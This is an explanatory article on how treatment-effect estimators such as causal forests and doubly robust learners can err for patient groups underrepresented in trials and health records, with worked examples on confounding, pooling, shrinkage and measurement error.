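# Checking treatment-effect models on underrepresented patients before clinical use

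## What does a treatment-effect estimator predict, and whose data is it built from?

A treatment-effect estimator is a statistical or machine-learning model that predicts how much a treatment would change a patient's outcome, compared with another treatment or none. Doctors have mostly relied on the average effect across everyone in a trial, assuming that each patient will respond roughly that way. An estimator instead uses what the clinic knows about a patient, such as age, sex and kidney function, to estimate the effect for similar patients. One UK model, for example, helps doctors choose among drugs for type 2 diabetes.

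Researchers fit these models to trial data or health records, both of which include many patients of some kinds and hardly any of others. So a model can do well on average and still be badly wrong about women over 75 with failing kidneys. Hospitals would like to find such errors before their doctors rely on the model, but this is difficult because nobody ever observes the quantity it predicts.

### One patient, two drugs

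A doctor is choosing between drug A and drug B for a 78-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. The outcome of interest is how far her long-term blood sugar falls over the next year. Her potential outcomes, as statisticians call them, are Y(1), the fall she would have on drug A, and Y(0), the fall she would have on drug B. Once the doctor prescribes one drug, only the outcome under that drug can happen. If she takes drug A, switching her to drug B the following year wouldn't reveal Y(0), because she would be a year older and would already have taken drug A for a year.

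The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is her individual treatment effect. It can't be observed, and this is called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* that ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem. Researchers can compare a forecast of who will develop diabetes with who actually does.

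The table below shows both potential outcomes for four invented patients, although only one could be observed for a real patient. Falls in long-term blood sugar are measured in mmol/mol, and a larger fall is better.

| Patient | Recorded characteristics | Y(1), fall on A | Y(0), fall on B | Individual effect | Drug taken | Fall on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman, 78, poor kidney function | 6 | 10 | −4 | B | 10 |
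| 2 | Woman, 78, poor kidney function | 12 | 10 | +2 | B | 10 |
| 3 | Woman, 78, normal kidney function | 15 | 10 | +5 | A | 15 |
| 4 | Man, 55, normal kidney function | 20 | 11 | +9 | A | 20 |

The mean of the effect column over all four patients is the average treatment effect, +3 in favour of drug A. The mean over the three women is the group average effect for women over 75, +1. The mean over patients who share the same recorded characteristics is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

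τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X is everything on a patient's record, x is one particular combination of values, and E[… | X = x] is the average among patients with that combination. For 78-year-old women with poor kidney function, τ(x) is the mean of −4 and +2, which is −1. This group does slightly better on drug B, although the overall average favours A.

A model's predicted effect for a patient is its estimate of τ(x), the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) usefully interprets this as the effect to expect in a random individual with the patient's characteristics. Because it is an average, it can differ from the patient's own effect. Patient 2 would gain 2 points from drug A, but a perfect model would still predict −1 for her because nothing on her record distinguishes her from patient 1. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) firmly distinguish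 the two effects in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*. The distinction is easily lost because many papers call the CATE an "individualized treatment effect", including *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026).

In this example, kidney function is an effect modifier, a characteristic that changes the size of the effect. For 78-year-old women, τ(x) is −1 if kidney function is poor and +5 if it is normal. A modifier that isn't recorded can't be included in x, so τ(x) averages the effect over patients who differ in it.

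### What trials and health records each supply

A researcher with real data would see only the recorded characteristics and the last two columns. Patients on drug A had an average fall of 17.5 and patients on drug B a fall of 10, so A looks better by 7.5 points, but the true average effect is 3. The gap is too large because doctors gave drug A to the patients with healthy kidneys, who respond best to it. This is called confounding, which happens when the reasons patients got a treatment also affect their outcomes.

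A randomised trial breaks that link by assigning the drug by chance. With two equal arms, every participant has a 50% chance of getting drug A regardless of her kidney function, so the arms differ systematically only in the drug. Treatments in health records were not assigned at random. Severely ill patients tend to get more aggressive treatment, as Feuerriegel and colleagues note, so in a naive comparison the harm caused by their illness looks like an effect of the treatment.

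An estimator fitted to records instead tries to compare drug A with drug B among patients with the same characteristics. For that to work, two assumptions must hold, which *Reliable Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) sets out. W = 1 denotes a patient who took drug A, and W = 0 denotes one who took drug B.

- No confounding: (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ W | X. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, which drug they took has nothing to do with how they would have fared on either.
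- Overlap: 0 < e(x) < 1, where e(x), the propensity score, is the probability that a patient with characteristics x takes drug A. Patients of every kind have some chance of turning up on both drugs.

Analysts cannot confirm the first assumption from the data. If patients of a certain race or income get a drug more readily for unrecorded reasons, the estimate may be biased, and nothing in the dataset would show it. Analysts can at least calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result, a technique that goes back to a 1959 study of smoking and cancer.

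Overlap is easier to check, and the invented table lacks it because neither woman with poor kidneys took drug A. One remedy that Feuerriegel and colleagues mention is to leave such groups out of the analysis. This avoids predictions that the data can't support, but it also means that the patients with the least evidence get no prediction.

A well-run trial satisfies both assumptions by design, but only for the people it enrolled. If it excluded everyone with poor kidney function, it provides no data on how those patients respond to either drug. A model fitted to the trial will usually still give an estimate for such a patient, extrapolated from people with healthy kidneys.

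Another condition, consistency, requires "the treatment" to mean one definite thing. *Causal Inference* (2025) gives the classic example of a violation, the "effect of obesity" on heart disease, which is poorly defined because obesity is not a treatment that a doctor can give in a standard form.

Records are still useful, mainly because they can provide larger samples than randomised trials and include patients whom trials can't. Differences in effect between patients are much harder to estimate than an average effect and need large samples. For some groups, including pregnant women, cost or ethics can rule out randomisation altogether.

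### From data to a predicted effect

The simplest estimators, called T-learners, fit a separate outcome model for each treatment arm, one to the patients who took drug A and another to those who took drug B. The predicted effect for a new patient is the drug A model's prediction minus the drug B model's.

An S-learner is a single model that takes the treatment as an input, along with patient characteristics such as age and kidney function. The analyst runs it twice for the same patient, once with the drug set to A and once with B, and takes the difference between the two predictions.

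Doubly robust learners start from outcome models m₁(x) and m₀(x) for the two drugs and then correct them. For each patient the method builds a stand-in for the effect nobody saw,

m₁(x) − m₀(x) + [W / e(x)] · (Y − m₁(x)) − [(1 − W) / (1 − e(x))] · (Y − m₀(x)),

and fits a final model to the stand-ins. The last two terms shift the estimate by however much the patient's real outcome missed its prediction, with extra weight if the drug was an unusual choice for someone like her. On average the stand-ins come out right if either the outcome models or the propensity score is right, which is where the name comes from.

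Causal forests grow many decision trees. Each tree splits patients by traits such as age or kidney function, choosing the splits that best separate large treatment effects from small ones. The method compares patients on the two drugs within each final group, then combines the trees. Causal forests also provide rigorous uncertainty estimates, which many rival methods lack.

Feuerriegel and colleagues find no clear rules for choosing among the learners. Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods, including neural networks and all four of these families, on two large stroke trials.

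### Predicting an outcome is a different job

Most prediction models in clinical use predict outcomes, such as the chance that a patient will develop diabetes or die within five years, rather than treatment effects. In an example from Feuerriegel and colleagues, a patient's five-year risk of death is 20% without a drug and 15% with it. The treatment effect is the difference of five percentage points, but a risk score gives only the 20%.

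A patient at higher risk of a bad outcome can benefit less from treatment than one at lower risk. For example, one patient might have a 40% risk of death that the drug leaves unchanged, while another has a 10% risk that the drug cuts to 5%. A hospital that treats by risk score will pick the first patient, who gains nothing. Similarly, Bi and colleagues point out that a group with high outcome risk need not have a different treatment effect.

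Subtracting two fairly accurate outcome predictions can still give an inaccurate treatment effect. Suppose the true risks are 20% and 15%, and a model predicts 21% and 13%. Errors of one and two points would look acceptable in a validation table, but the predicted effect is eight points instead of five, which is 60% too large.

Changing the treatment entry in an ordinary risk model can also mislead because the treatment may affect the model's other inputs. Feuerriegel and colleagues describe a patient with a high body mass index whose doctor recommends quitting smoking. If an analyst switches "smoker" to "non-smoker" but leaves the body mass index alone, the prediction ignores the change in body mass index that quitting would cause.

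Doctors can turn a predicted effect into a treatment decision by comparing it with a threshold. The stroke trials measured bad outcomes (either death alone, or death and dependency combined), so a negative effect meant that aspirin helped. Chen and colleagues put patients with a predicted effect below zero in a benefit group and everyone else in a harm group. Zero is the natural threshold if a treatment costs nothing and has no side effects. Otherwise the threshold changes. For example, a doctor might prescribe drug A only if it is predicted to lower blood sugar by at least 3 points more than drug B.

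When a threshold decides treatment, prediction errors matter far more if they change which drug a patient gets. If the model predicts +9 for a patient whose true τ(x) is +5, she gets drug A either way. If it predicts +4 for the 78-year-old women with poor kidney function, whose true τ(x) is −1, they get the wrong drug.

### Underserved and underrepresented

"Underserved" and "underrepresented" are often confused. An underserved group gets less or worse care than it needs, while an underrepresented group has too few patients in the training data, in number or relative to those who will be treated, for a model to learn the treatment's effects on them well. UK research guidance adds to the confusion. *Do pregnant people have opportunities to participate in clinical trials?* (Burrow, Hinton and Clarke, 2025) describes how the guidance counts pregnant people among the "under-served groups", although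 the problem the guidance addresses is their absence from studies.

Patients can be underserved by health care without being underrepresented in the data, and the reverse also happens. Black Americans face well-documented disparities in care. Yet they make up 20.3% of the participants with health records in All of Us, a US research programme that recruits for diversity, compared with around 14% of the US population, according to Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*. By contrast, a well-insured man on dialysis may have excellent doctors and still belong to a group that almost no heart-drug trial has enrolled.

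### Who is missing from trials

A useful measure of a group's representation is its share of trial participants divided by its share of people with the disease. A ratio of 1 means proportional representation, and 0.5 means half the expected participants. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* (Cheng, Li and Mao, 2026) calculates this ratio for 329 trials behind US cancer drug approvals from 2018 to 2024, using new US cancer cases for the disease share. *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023* (Rivera, Magalong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for women in 1,079 cardiovascular and metabolic trials, using how common each disease is in women.

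| Group | Trials | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | Cancer | 0.26 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Hispanic patients | Cancer | 0.50 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Asian or Pacific Islander patients | Cancer | 1.50 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Patients aged 65 and over | Cancer | 0.86 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Women | Cancer | 0.83 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Women | Atrial fibrillation | 0.59 | Rivera and colleagues |
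| Women | Coronary heart disease | 0.66 | Rivera and colleagues |
| Women | Stroke | 0.74 | Rivera and colleagues |
| Women | Obesity | 1.44 | Rivera and colleagues |

**Race and ethnicity.** Cheng and colleagues found no significant improvement for Black or Hispanic participants over the period, although a 2022 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demand enrolment plans. *Race and trial region changes in cancer clinical trials* (Hirano, Hanada and Maeda, 2026) covers 92 cancer approvals and reports that Black people made up between 2.3% and 3.3% of participants throughout 2013 to 2024. Over the same period, the share of participants enrolled in Asia rose from 7.4% to 19.7%. That makes the 1.50 for Asian patients hard to interpret, because many of those participants probably live in China, Japan or Korea, and their results may not apply to Asian Americans with different diets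 and hospitals.

Beyond cancer, Zaaijer and Groen (2025), in *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, report that only 20 of 341 pivotal trials (6%) enrolled enough people from all four of the largest US racial and ethnic groups. They compared enrollment with the census, so a trial of a disease that mostly affects one group could fall short even if its participants reflected the patients who have the disease. The 6% is therefore best taken as a rough figure.

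Race probably matters to a drug's effect mostly as a stand-in for other factors, such as genetic variants. Zaaijer and Groen give the example of a variant in a gene for a drug-processing enzyme. About 76.5% of people with African ancestry carry the variant, compared with 2.78% of people with European ancestry. A model can't learn how a factor changes a drug's effect if that factor hardly varies among the patients in its data.

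**Sex.** Women now make up about half of trial participants across all drugs approved in the US, according to *Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies*. They are underrepresented in trials for particular diseases, most of all heart disease. Women were 41.0% of the 1.4 million participants that Rivera and colleagues counted, but 34.2% in drug trials and 22.1% in trials on acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies). The atrial fibrillation ratio seems less reliable than the others because it depends on an estimate that 65% of US patients are women, and a lower estimate would raise it.

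**Age.** *Inclusion of older adults in UK clinical research* (Patel, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that people over 85 made up between 3% and 5% of recruits to English health research in 2022 to 2024, depending on the denominator. That is above their 2.4% share of the population, but sick people are older on average than the population. Most heart failure in the UK occurs in people over 75, yet only about a quarter of recruits to heart failure studies run by the cardiovascular speciality were that old.

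Trials can enroll few older patients even when they set no upper age limit. *Availability of age-stratified evidence for GLP1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors* (Stüdemann, Gollasch and Engeli, 2026) examined 106 trial populations for six widely used diabetes, obesity and heart drugs. STEP 1, a trial of semaglutide for obesity, had no upper age limit, but only 11 of its nearly 2,000 participants were 75 or over. Heart failure trials enrolled a much larger share of older patients, and in DELIVER 37.5% of participants were over 75. The review found no data on patients aged 65 and over for more than half of the 106 populations.

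**Kidney disease.** Colombijn, Idema and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease in Clinical Trials*, reviewed 1,194 trials of drugs that prevent cardiovascular disease. Doctors prescribe such drugs to more than 90% of patients with chronic kidney disease, but 74% of the trials excluded at least some of these patients and only 13% reported any results for them. The share of trials with such exclusions has risen from 66% to 79% since 2000. Safety explains some of the exclusions, but even among trials of drugs that needed no dose adjustment for weak kidneys, 63% excluded some of these patients.

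**Pregnancy.** *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety* reports that 4% of trials worldwide over the past decade allowed pregnant women to take part. It also cites a survey in which 79% of women took at least one medicine while pregnant. Reviews of trial registries found that between 52% and 97.8% of outbreak studies excluded pregnant women, according to *The inclusion of pregnant women in research during disease outbreaks globally*.

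*UK Dementia Trials Network* reports that over 80% of the world's people live in low- and middle-income countries, but high-income countries hosted 88.4% of 3,467 dementia trials. *Global patterns of hemophilia drug trials, hemophilia care, and health care measures* reports that 74.4% of haemophilia trial sites were in high-income countries and none were in low-income countries.

### How gaps in health records differ

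Health records include patients whom trials often exclude, such as the frail, the pregnant and people on dialysis, because nobody has to meet eligibility criteria to appear in them. But records miss people who don't reach care. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* describes people who drop out of the data because they cannot afford treatment or get to it late. Records can also skew toward women, who are scarce in many heart trials. *Using electronic health records to understand multimorbidity in older people* found women overrepresented in almost every record study it reviewed, probably because men see doctors less often.

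The bigger difference is that a patient's records can be incomplete. US hospitals generally don't see care that patients receive elsewhere. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which patients with patchy records had up to 17 times as much misclassification in key variables as patients with nearly complete records. In an effect estimator's data, a patient who gets drug A from another clinic looks untreated, and one who goes to another hospital for a stroke appears not to have had one. If one group's care is more scattered than another's, as immigrants' care often is, its estimated effects will be inaccurate even when the data include many of its patients.

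Researchers often respond by keeping only patients with complete records, but this brings back the first problem. Acitores Cortina and colleagues applied 19 common completeness filters, one at a time, to four databases covering about 12 million patients. In three of the four, the filters affected Black patients most. At Cedars-Sinai, a large Los Angeles hospital system, 16 of the 19 filters removed significantly more Black patients than white ones. A researcher there must either keep patients with incomplete records or drop them, and both choices disadvantage Black patients most.

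Gaps in trial data are fairly easy to spot because the eligibility criteria are public and most reports describe who took part. Finding gaps in medical records usually takes a second source, such as insurance claims, and sometimes the field that defines the group is empty. In Columbia University's database of 7.1 million patients, race is unknown for 60% and ethnicity for 73%. A model could train on all the patients with missing data, but nobody could measure how well it works for the groups they belong to.

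## Why do errors fall more heavily on groups with little data?

Suppose a hospital finds that its model is less accurate for women over 75 with poor kidney function than for other patients. Errors in a small group like this can have at least six causes. Collecting more data of the same kind, with patients in the same proportions and the same information about each, sometimes fixes the problem, but some of the causes would persist in a dataset of any size.

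| Cause | What goes wrong for the small group | Would more data of the same kind cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Chance has a large influence on its estimates | Yes, but slowly |
| Pooling | The model applies a formula that fits other patients | No, unless the model can fit the group differently |
| Regularisation | A penalty pulls its effect toward the average | Usually |
| Missing effect modifier | The model averages over a trait that matters more in this group | No |
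| Confounding or poor overlap | Its patients on the two drugs aren't comparable, or hardly any took one of them | Not confounding; sometimes poor overlap |
| Poor measurement | Its outcomes or characteristics are less accurate | No |

### Noise

An estimate from a few patients can be far off by chance, even if the method is perfect. In a randomised trial, the typical size of this chance error in a group average effect is the standard error:

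SE = √(s²/n₁ + s²/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of the group's patients on drug A and drug B, and s is the standard deviation of the outcome among patients on the same drug. Suppose a trial splits 4,000 patients evenly between the drugs, and s is 10 mmol/mol. A group that makes up 10% of the patients has 200 on each drug, so its standard error is 1.0 mmol/mol, compared with 0.33 for the other 3,600 patients. A group that makes up 1% has a standard error of 3.2, which is larger than the average effect in the earlier invented example.

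The error shrinks with the square root of group size, so halving it takes four times as many patients. A trial of 16,000 patients with the same mix would cut the error to 0.5 for the 10% group and 0.17 for the majority, but the first would still be three times the second. Closing that gap would require recruiting a larger share of patients from the small group.

Causal estimates from health records show the same pattern. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) reports simulations modelled on two US intensive-care databases, one with about 31,000 White and 4,000 Black patients and the other with about 4,000 White and 400 Black patients. As the smaller group's share fell from 50% to 10%, the estimates tended to become less accurate and more variable.

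### One formula for everyone

Pooling means fitting one formula to all patients together. If the groups respond differently, the formula will mostly fit the larger one. Zhao (2024), in *CATE Estimation with Imbalanced Covariates*, works this out for a simulated randomised trial in which a minority makes up a share p of the patients. This is a student's honours thesis, and the patients and effects in the example are invented, but the algebra is easy to check. The true effects are:

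- Minority: τ = X₁ + X₂ + X₄
- Majority: τ = X₂ + X₄ + X₅

X₁ is 1 for minority patients and 0 for everyone else. X₂ is a yes-or-no trait that half the patients have. X₄ and X₅ are measurements with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, unrelated to each other or to which group a patient is in. X₅ could be a blood test result that changes the drug's effect in the majority but not in the minority.

An analyst now fits a linear model without interactions, which gives each characteristic a single coefficient for all patients. With enough data, the coefficients of X₁, X₂ and X₄ come out correctly as 1. The trouble is X₅, whose coefficient should be 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. If the model uses a compromise value b, its prediction is off by (1 − b)X₅ for a majority patient and by bX₅ for a minority patient. The average of X₅² is 1, so the mean squared error over all patients is

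(1 − p)(1 − b)² + p·b².

Least squares picks the b that minimizes this. Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 1 − p, which Zhao also reaches with matrix algebra. The mean squared error is then (1 − p)² for the minority and p² for the majority.

If the minority makes up 10% of patients, b is 0.9, and the errors are 0.81 for the minority and 0.01 for the majority, a ratio of 81. The predicted effect is then 1.8 too high for a minority patient with an X₅ of 2, but only 0.2 too low for a majority patient with the same test result. If the minority makes up 30% of patients, the ratio is about 5, and at 50% the errors are equal.

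This error depends on the minority's share of the patients, so a larger sample with the same share doesn't remove it. Zhao splits each group's total error into this error and a noise term that vanishes as the sample grows. Ten times as many patients would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong coefficient, 0.9.

The error is also easy to miss with a check that compares only group averages. Because X₅ averages zero, predictions that are too high for some minority patients cancel out those that are too low for others, and the model gets the minority's average effect exactly right.

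An interaction term, X₁ × X₅, would solve the problem by giving the minority its own coefficient for the blood test. That coefficient would be noisier because only minority patients provide information about it. In Zhao's simulations, the stand-ins for each patient's effect scatter around the true effect with a variance of about 7. With 4,000 patients, that implies a noise variance of roughly 7/4,000 = 0.002 for a shared coefficient and 7/400 = 0.018 for the minority's own. The interaction term is clearly worthwhile because it removes 0.81 of error and adds only about 0.016 of noise, or somewhat more given that Zhao found more scatter in the minority.

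But suppose the two groups' coefficients differed by 0.1 instead of 1. The minority's error from pooling would then be only 0.008, and adding the interaction term would make predictions for the minority worse. In this simple setting, pooling is better for the minority whenever the true difference between the groups is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, here about 0.14. Analysts don't know the true difference, and they can't estimate it well for a small group.

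### Causal forests can neglect small groups too

A causal forest can model each group's treatment effect separately because its trees can split patients by group. Zhao trained forests on 4,000 simulated patients, averaging over 50 runs for each minority share. When the minority was scarce, the forests still predicted less accurately for it than for the majority. Errors were equal when the minority made up about 30% of patients, and above that share the majority had the larger errors. Zhao's explanation is that the majority's effect is harder to learn because it includes the extra X₅ term. If that is right, equal group sizes aren't a natural target, because some groups need more data than others.

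The way a forest chooses its splits helps explain the gap. A tree picks the split with the highest value of

n_L · n_R · (τ̂_L − τ̂_R)²,

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of patients on the two sides and τ̂_L and τ̂_R are their estimated effects. In Zhao's example, belonging to the minority raises the effect by 1 on average, and so does having trait X₂. Splitting 4,000 patients by X₂ scores 2,000 × 2,000 × 1² = 4 million. Splitting off a minority of 400 scores 400 × 3,600 × 1² = 1.44 million, and splitting off a minority of 40 scores under 160,000. So a tree tends to split on other traits first, and each of those splits leaves fewer minority patients together for a later one to separate.

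Zhao built the example to make the groups differ, so it can't show how often real drugs behave like this or how large the gap would be. In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of learners (causal forests, S-, T- and X-learners and a doubly robust learner) on a simulated randomised experiment with groups of 150 and 100 people. Although the inputs included group membership, the average predictions within groups were still off, by amounts that varied between learners.

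Their explanation is that a learner minimises its error over everyone, so errors that cancel out overall need not cancel out within a group defined later. They also say that larger samples would not change the bias. That is certain for only one of their predictors, which they made by adding group-specific errors to the true effects. For the real learners, 250 people seem too few to show whether the bias would persist in larger samples.

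### A pull toward the average

Most learners use regularisation, a penalty on complicated models that stops them from fitting noise. A common form penalises large differences between a group's effect and the overall average. In a simple version, the model's estimate of that difference is

d · n / (n + λ),

where d is the difference in the raw data, n is the number of patients in the group and λ is the strength of the penalty.

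Suppose drug A lowers blood sugar by 3 points more than drug B on average, but by 1 point less in older women with poor kidney function. The true effect for these women is therefore 4 points below the average effect. With λ = 100 and 40 such women in the data, the model keeps only 29% of that difference, so on average its predicted effect for them is +1.9 and they get the wrong drug. The average prediction falls to zero with 300 women, −0.2 with 400, and −0.9 with 4,000.

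More data therefore solves the problem if the penalty weight λ stays the same. But some software averages the error over all patients before adding the penalty, which effectively increases λ in proportion to the number of patients. More data then doesn't help the small group until the analyst retunes the penalty.

Persson and colleagues point out that some penalties can remove group membership from a model altogether. They also describe a hypothetical model of who benefits most from COVID-19 vaccination, trained on trials with too few African Americans. The model would pull the estimate for African Americans down toward the population average, although their risk from the disease was higher than average. A health agency might then direct too little outreach to them.

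In *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance*, Xu, Maity and Dubin (2026) studied the same pull in models of the risk of death. Their intensive-care data included 37,043 Caucasian patients but only 522 Asian patients, of whom 49 died. Overall death rates were similar, at 9.8% for Caucasian patients and 9.4% for Asian patients. But among patients admitted with cardiac arrest, 41% of the Asian patients died (11 of 27), compared with 21% of the Caucasian patients. Standard methods, with or without a penalty, failed to detect differences of this kind. Dropping the penalty isn't a solution, because with so few deaths the estimates become unstable or can't be computed.

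Regularisation accepts some bias in exchange for less noise, and it is often hard to tell whether this made the estimates for a particular group more accurate. GALLIUM, a trial of 1,202 people with follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer, compared two drug combinations. Overall, the newer combination cut the rate of progression or death by about a third (hazard ratio 0.66). But in the patients with the lowest-risk disease, only 40 of whom progressed or died, the ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm.

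*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the trial with six versions of shrinkage, which pulls each group's result toward the overall one, much as regularisation does. The low-risk group's original result suggested harm, but all six versions suggested benefit, with ratios between 0.68 and 0.89 depending on the strength of the pull. The true effect in this group is unknown, so the trial can't show whether shrinkage corrected the estimate or made it less accurate.

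Wolbers and colleagues also simulated trials, where the true effects are known. In one set, the drug worked for most patients but did nothing for a group that made up 30% of them, so this group's true hazard ratio was 1. Applying the overall result to this group would suggest that the drug cut their event rate by about 32%. With shrinkage, the false benefit was between 9% and 21%. Separate estimates for the group were right on average, and their typical error in the log hazard ratio was 0.20, compared with 0.22 to 0.31 for shrinkage.

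### A modifier that nobody recorded

When an effect modifier isn't recorded, the average effect a model learns depends on the mix of patients it was trained on. For example, about 76.5% of people with African ancestry and 2.78% of people with European ancestry carry the enzyme variant mentioned earlier. Suppose a drug lowers blood sugar by 10 points in people without the variant and by 2 points in carriers. Suppose also that the patients in the training data are 95% European and 5% African in ancestry, but the data include neither their genotype nor their ancestry.

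About 6.5% of these patients are carriers, so the model predicts an effect of about 9.5 for everyone. The true average is 9.8 for patients with European ancestry and 3.9 for those with African ancestry, so the model is off by 0.3 points for the first group and 5.6 for the second. Adding a million patients with the same mix of ancestries would not change either error.

Recording ancestry would help only partly. The model could then learn the correct average gain of 3.9 points for patients with African ancestry, but three-quarters of them would gain 2 points and the rest would gain 10. Doctors would need the genetic test to tell the two groups apart.

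Researchers can easily overlook a modifier like this. If all the training patients had European ancestry, fewer than 3 in 100 would carry the variant. Adding it to the model would barely improve overall accuracy, so a test for it might not seem worth the cost. Some genetic dosing models for warfarin, a blood thinner, left out variants like this.

### Unequal access to treatment

Confounding can be worse in one group than in another because the groups get their treatments in different ways. Suppose patients with a steady income do 5 points better on either drug, perhaps because they can afford healthier food, and income isn't recorded. In the majority, income doesn't affect who gets drug A, so the comparison is fair. In a smaller group with poor insurance, most patients can get drug A only if they pay for it. As a result, 80% of the patients on drug A in that group have a steady income, compared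 with 20% of those on drug B. Drug A will then look 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 points better than it is, but only in the smaller group.

Collecting more records would make the wrong answer look more certain. Researchers would have to record income or randomise the treatment.

Differences in how sick patients are can mislead in the same way, even in a large dataset. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used a Korean stroke registry to compare a computer-generated policy for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots with doctors' own choices. Among 44,894 patients, the policy appeared to give better results (p = 0.0002). When Rhee removed the part of each outcome that the patient's condition on arrival could predict, the advantage shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee attributes the false advantage to confounding, because sicker patients got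 more intensive treatment. This is strong evidence that confounding can produce a convincing false result, but it doesn't show that the problem is worse in small groups.

Poor overlap affects small groups more. Among Rhee's patients, 58.9% took two antiplatelet drugs and only 1.7%, or about 760 people, took a single antiplatelet drug and no statin. If a group made up 1% of the registry and doctors treated its members like everyone else, only about eight of them would be on the rarer treatment.

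A group's estimate is noisier when few of its patients take one of the drugs. The group of 400 patients split evenly between drugs A and B had a standard error of 1.0 mmol/mol. If only 8 of the 400 take drug A, the standard error rises to 3.6 mmol/mol. A doubly robust learner would multiply each of those eight patients' prediction errors by 50, so one unusual patient could change the estimate for the whole group.

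More data helps if the treatment is rare in the group, because the number of treated patients eventually grows. It doesn't help if nobody in the group can get the treatment, for example because the drug's label excludes people with kidney failure. Fitting a separate model to the group won't solve this either, since, as Persson and colleagues note, that requires enough overlap between treated and untreated patients within the group.

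### Worse measurement in one group

Hospitals miss more outcomes in groups whose care is scattered, which can shrink a treatment's estimated benefit. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of stroke from 20% to 15%, a benefit of 5 percentage points. For most patients, the records capture 95% of strokes, so the risks appear to be 19% and 14.25% and the estimated benefit is 4.75 points. In a group for which the records capture only 60% of strokes, the risks appear to be 12% and 9%, and the estimated benefit is only 3 points.

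The error can also reverse the apparent effect, making a helpful drug look harmful. Patients on a new drug often have more check-ups, which find more of their strokes. If the group's records captured 90% of strokes among treated patients but only 60% among untreated ones, the risks would appear to be 13.5% with the drug and 12% without it.

Mistakes in recording who was treated usually weaken the estimated effect. If 30% of the patients listed as untreated got the drug from another clinic, the "untreated" risk in this example would fall from 20% to 18.5%, and the estimated benefit would fall from 5 percentage points to 3.5.

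Measurements of patients' characteristics can be inaccurate too. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high in patients with darker skin. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, which can make the kidneys of a frail patient with little muscle seem healthier than they are. If a measurement of an effect modifier contains as much random error as real variation, a linear model will on average estimate the modifier's influence at half its true size. A model fitted to everyone would mostly reflect the patients with accurate measurements and then apply the same relationships to patients with inaccurate ones.

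A larger sample would not reduce any of these errors, because it would contain the same proportion of measurement mistakes. Researchers would need better measurements, or a smaller set of accurate ones to estimate how far off the usual measurements are.

### When pooling helps the small group

Pooling data across groups causes errors only if the drug's effect differs between the groups or depends on something else that differs between them. Otherwise, the majority's data help estimate the effect in a small group, and a separate model for that group would not use them.

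Wolbers and colleagues simulated a drug's effect in 25 groups. When the drug worked equally well in all of them, the typical error in a group's log hazard ratio was 0.23 with separate estimates, 0.13 when the overall result was used for every group, and 0.13 to 0.17 with shrinkage. When effects varied strongly between groups, the typical error was 0.23 with either separate estimates or the overall result, and about 0.20 with shrinkage.

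Shrinkage was even better at finding the group for which the drug did nothing. It ranked that group worst in 62% to 67% of simulated trials, depending on the version, compared with 51% for separate estimates. Separate estimates more often picked another group that looked worse by chance. So a method can underestimate how much worse a drug works in one group and still be the best way to identify that group.

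Zhao compared separate models for minority and majority patients with a single model for both. Separate causal forests were more accurate when the outcomes contained little noise. With noisy outcomes, separate linear models did much worse than one combined model. Noise affected separate forests less, but once the training data fell to 1,000 patients, about 100 of them from the minority, they were less accurate than a single forest that gave minority patients extra weight.

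Studies of ordinary prediction models also suggest that a group can benefit from other people's data. *Representation Matters* (2021) models a group's error as depending on the number of training examples from that group and the total number. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not these data included any of them. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when these data included none from that source.

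Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share of the training data mattered more if the model already represented that group's images differently from other people's. This fits the logic of pooling, but the evidence is indirect because all their models had already been trained on a random mix of patients and none predicted treatment effects.

*Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity* (Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues, 2023) examined whether drugs work differently in people with additional long-term conditions, who are underrepresented in trials. The researchers combined individual data on 128,331 participants in 120 drug trials, covering 23 conditions from diabetes to migraine. They found no evidence that additional conditions changed how well the drugs worked, whether they counted the conditions, looked at common ones separately or used measures such as kidney function. The estimate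 for one class of diabetes drugs was precise enough to make a large change unlikely, but the estimate for steroids in asthma was too imprecise to rule one out.

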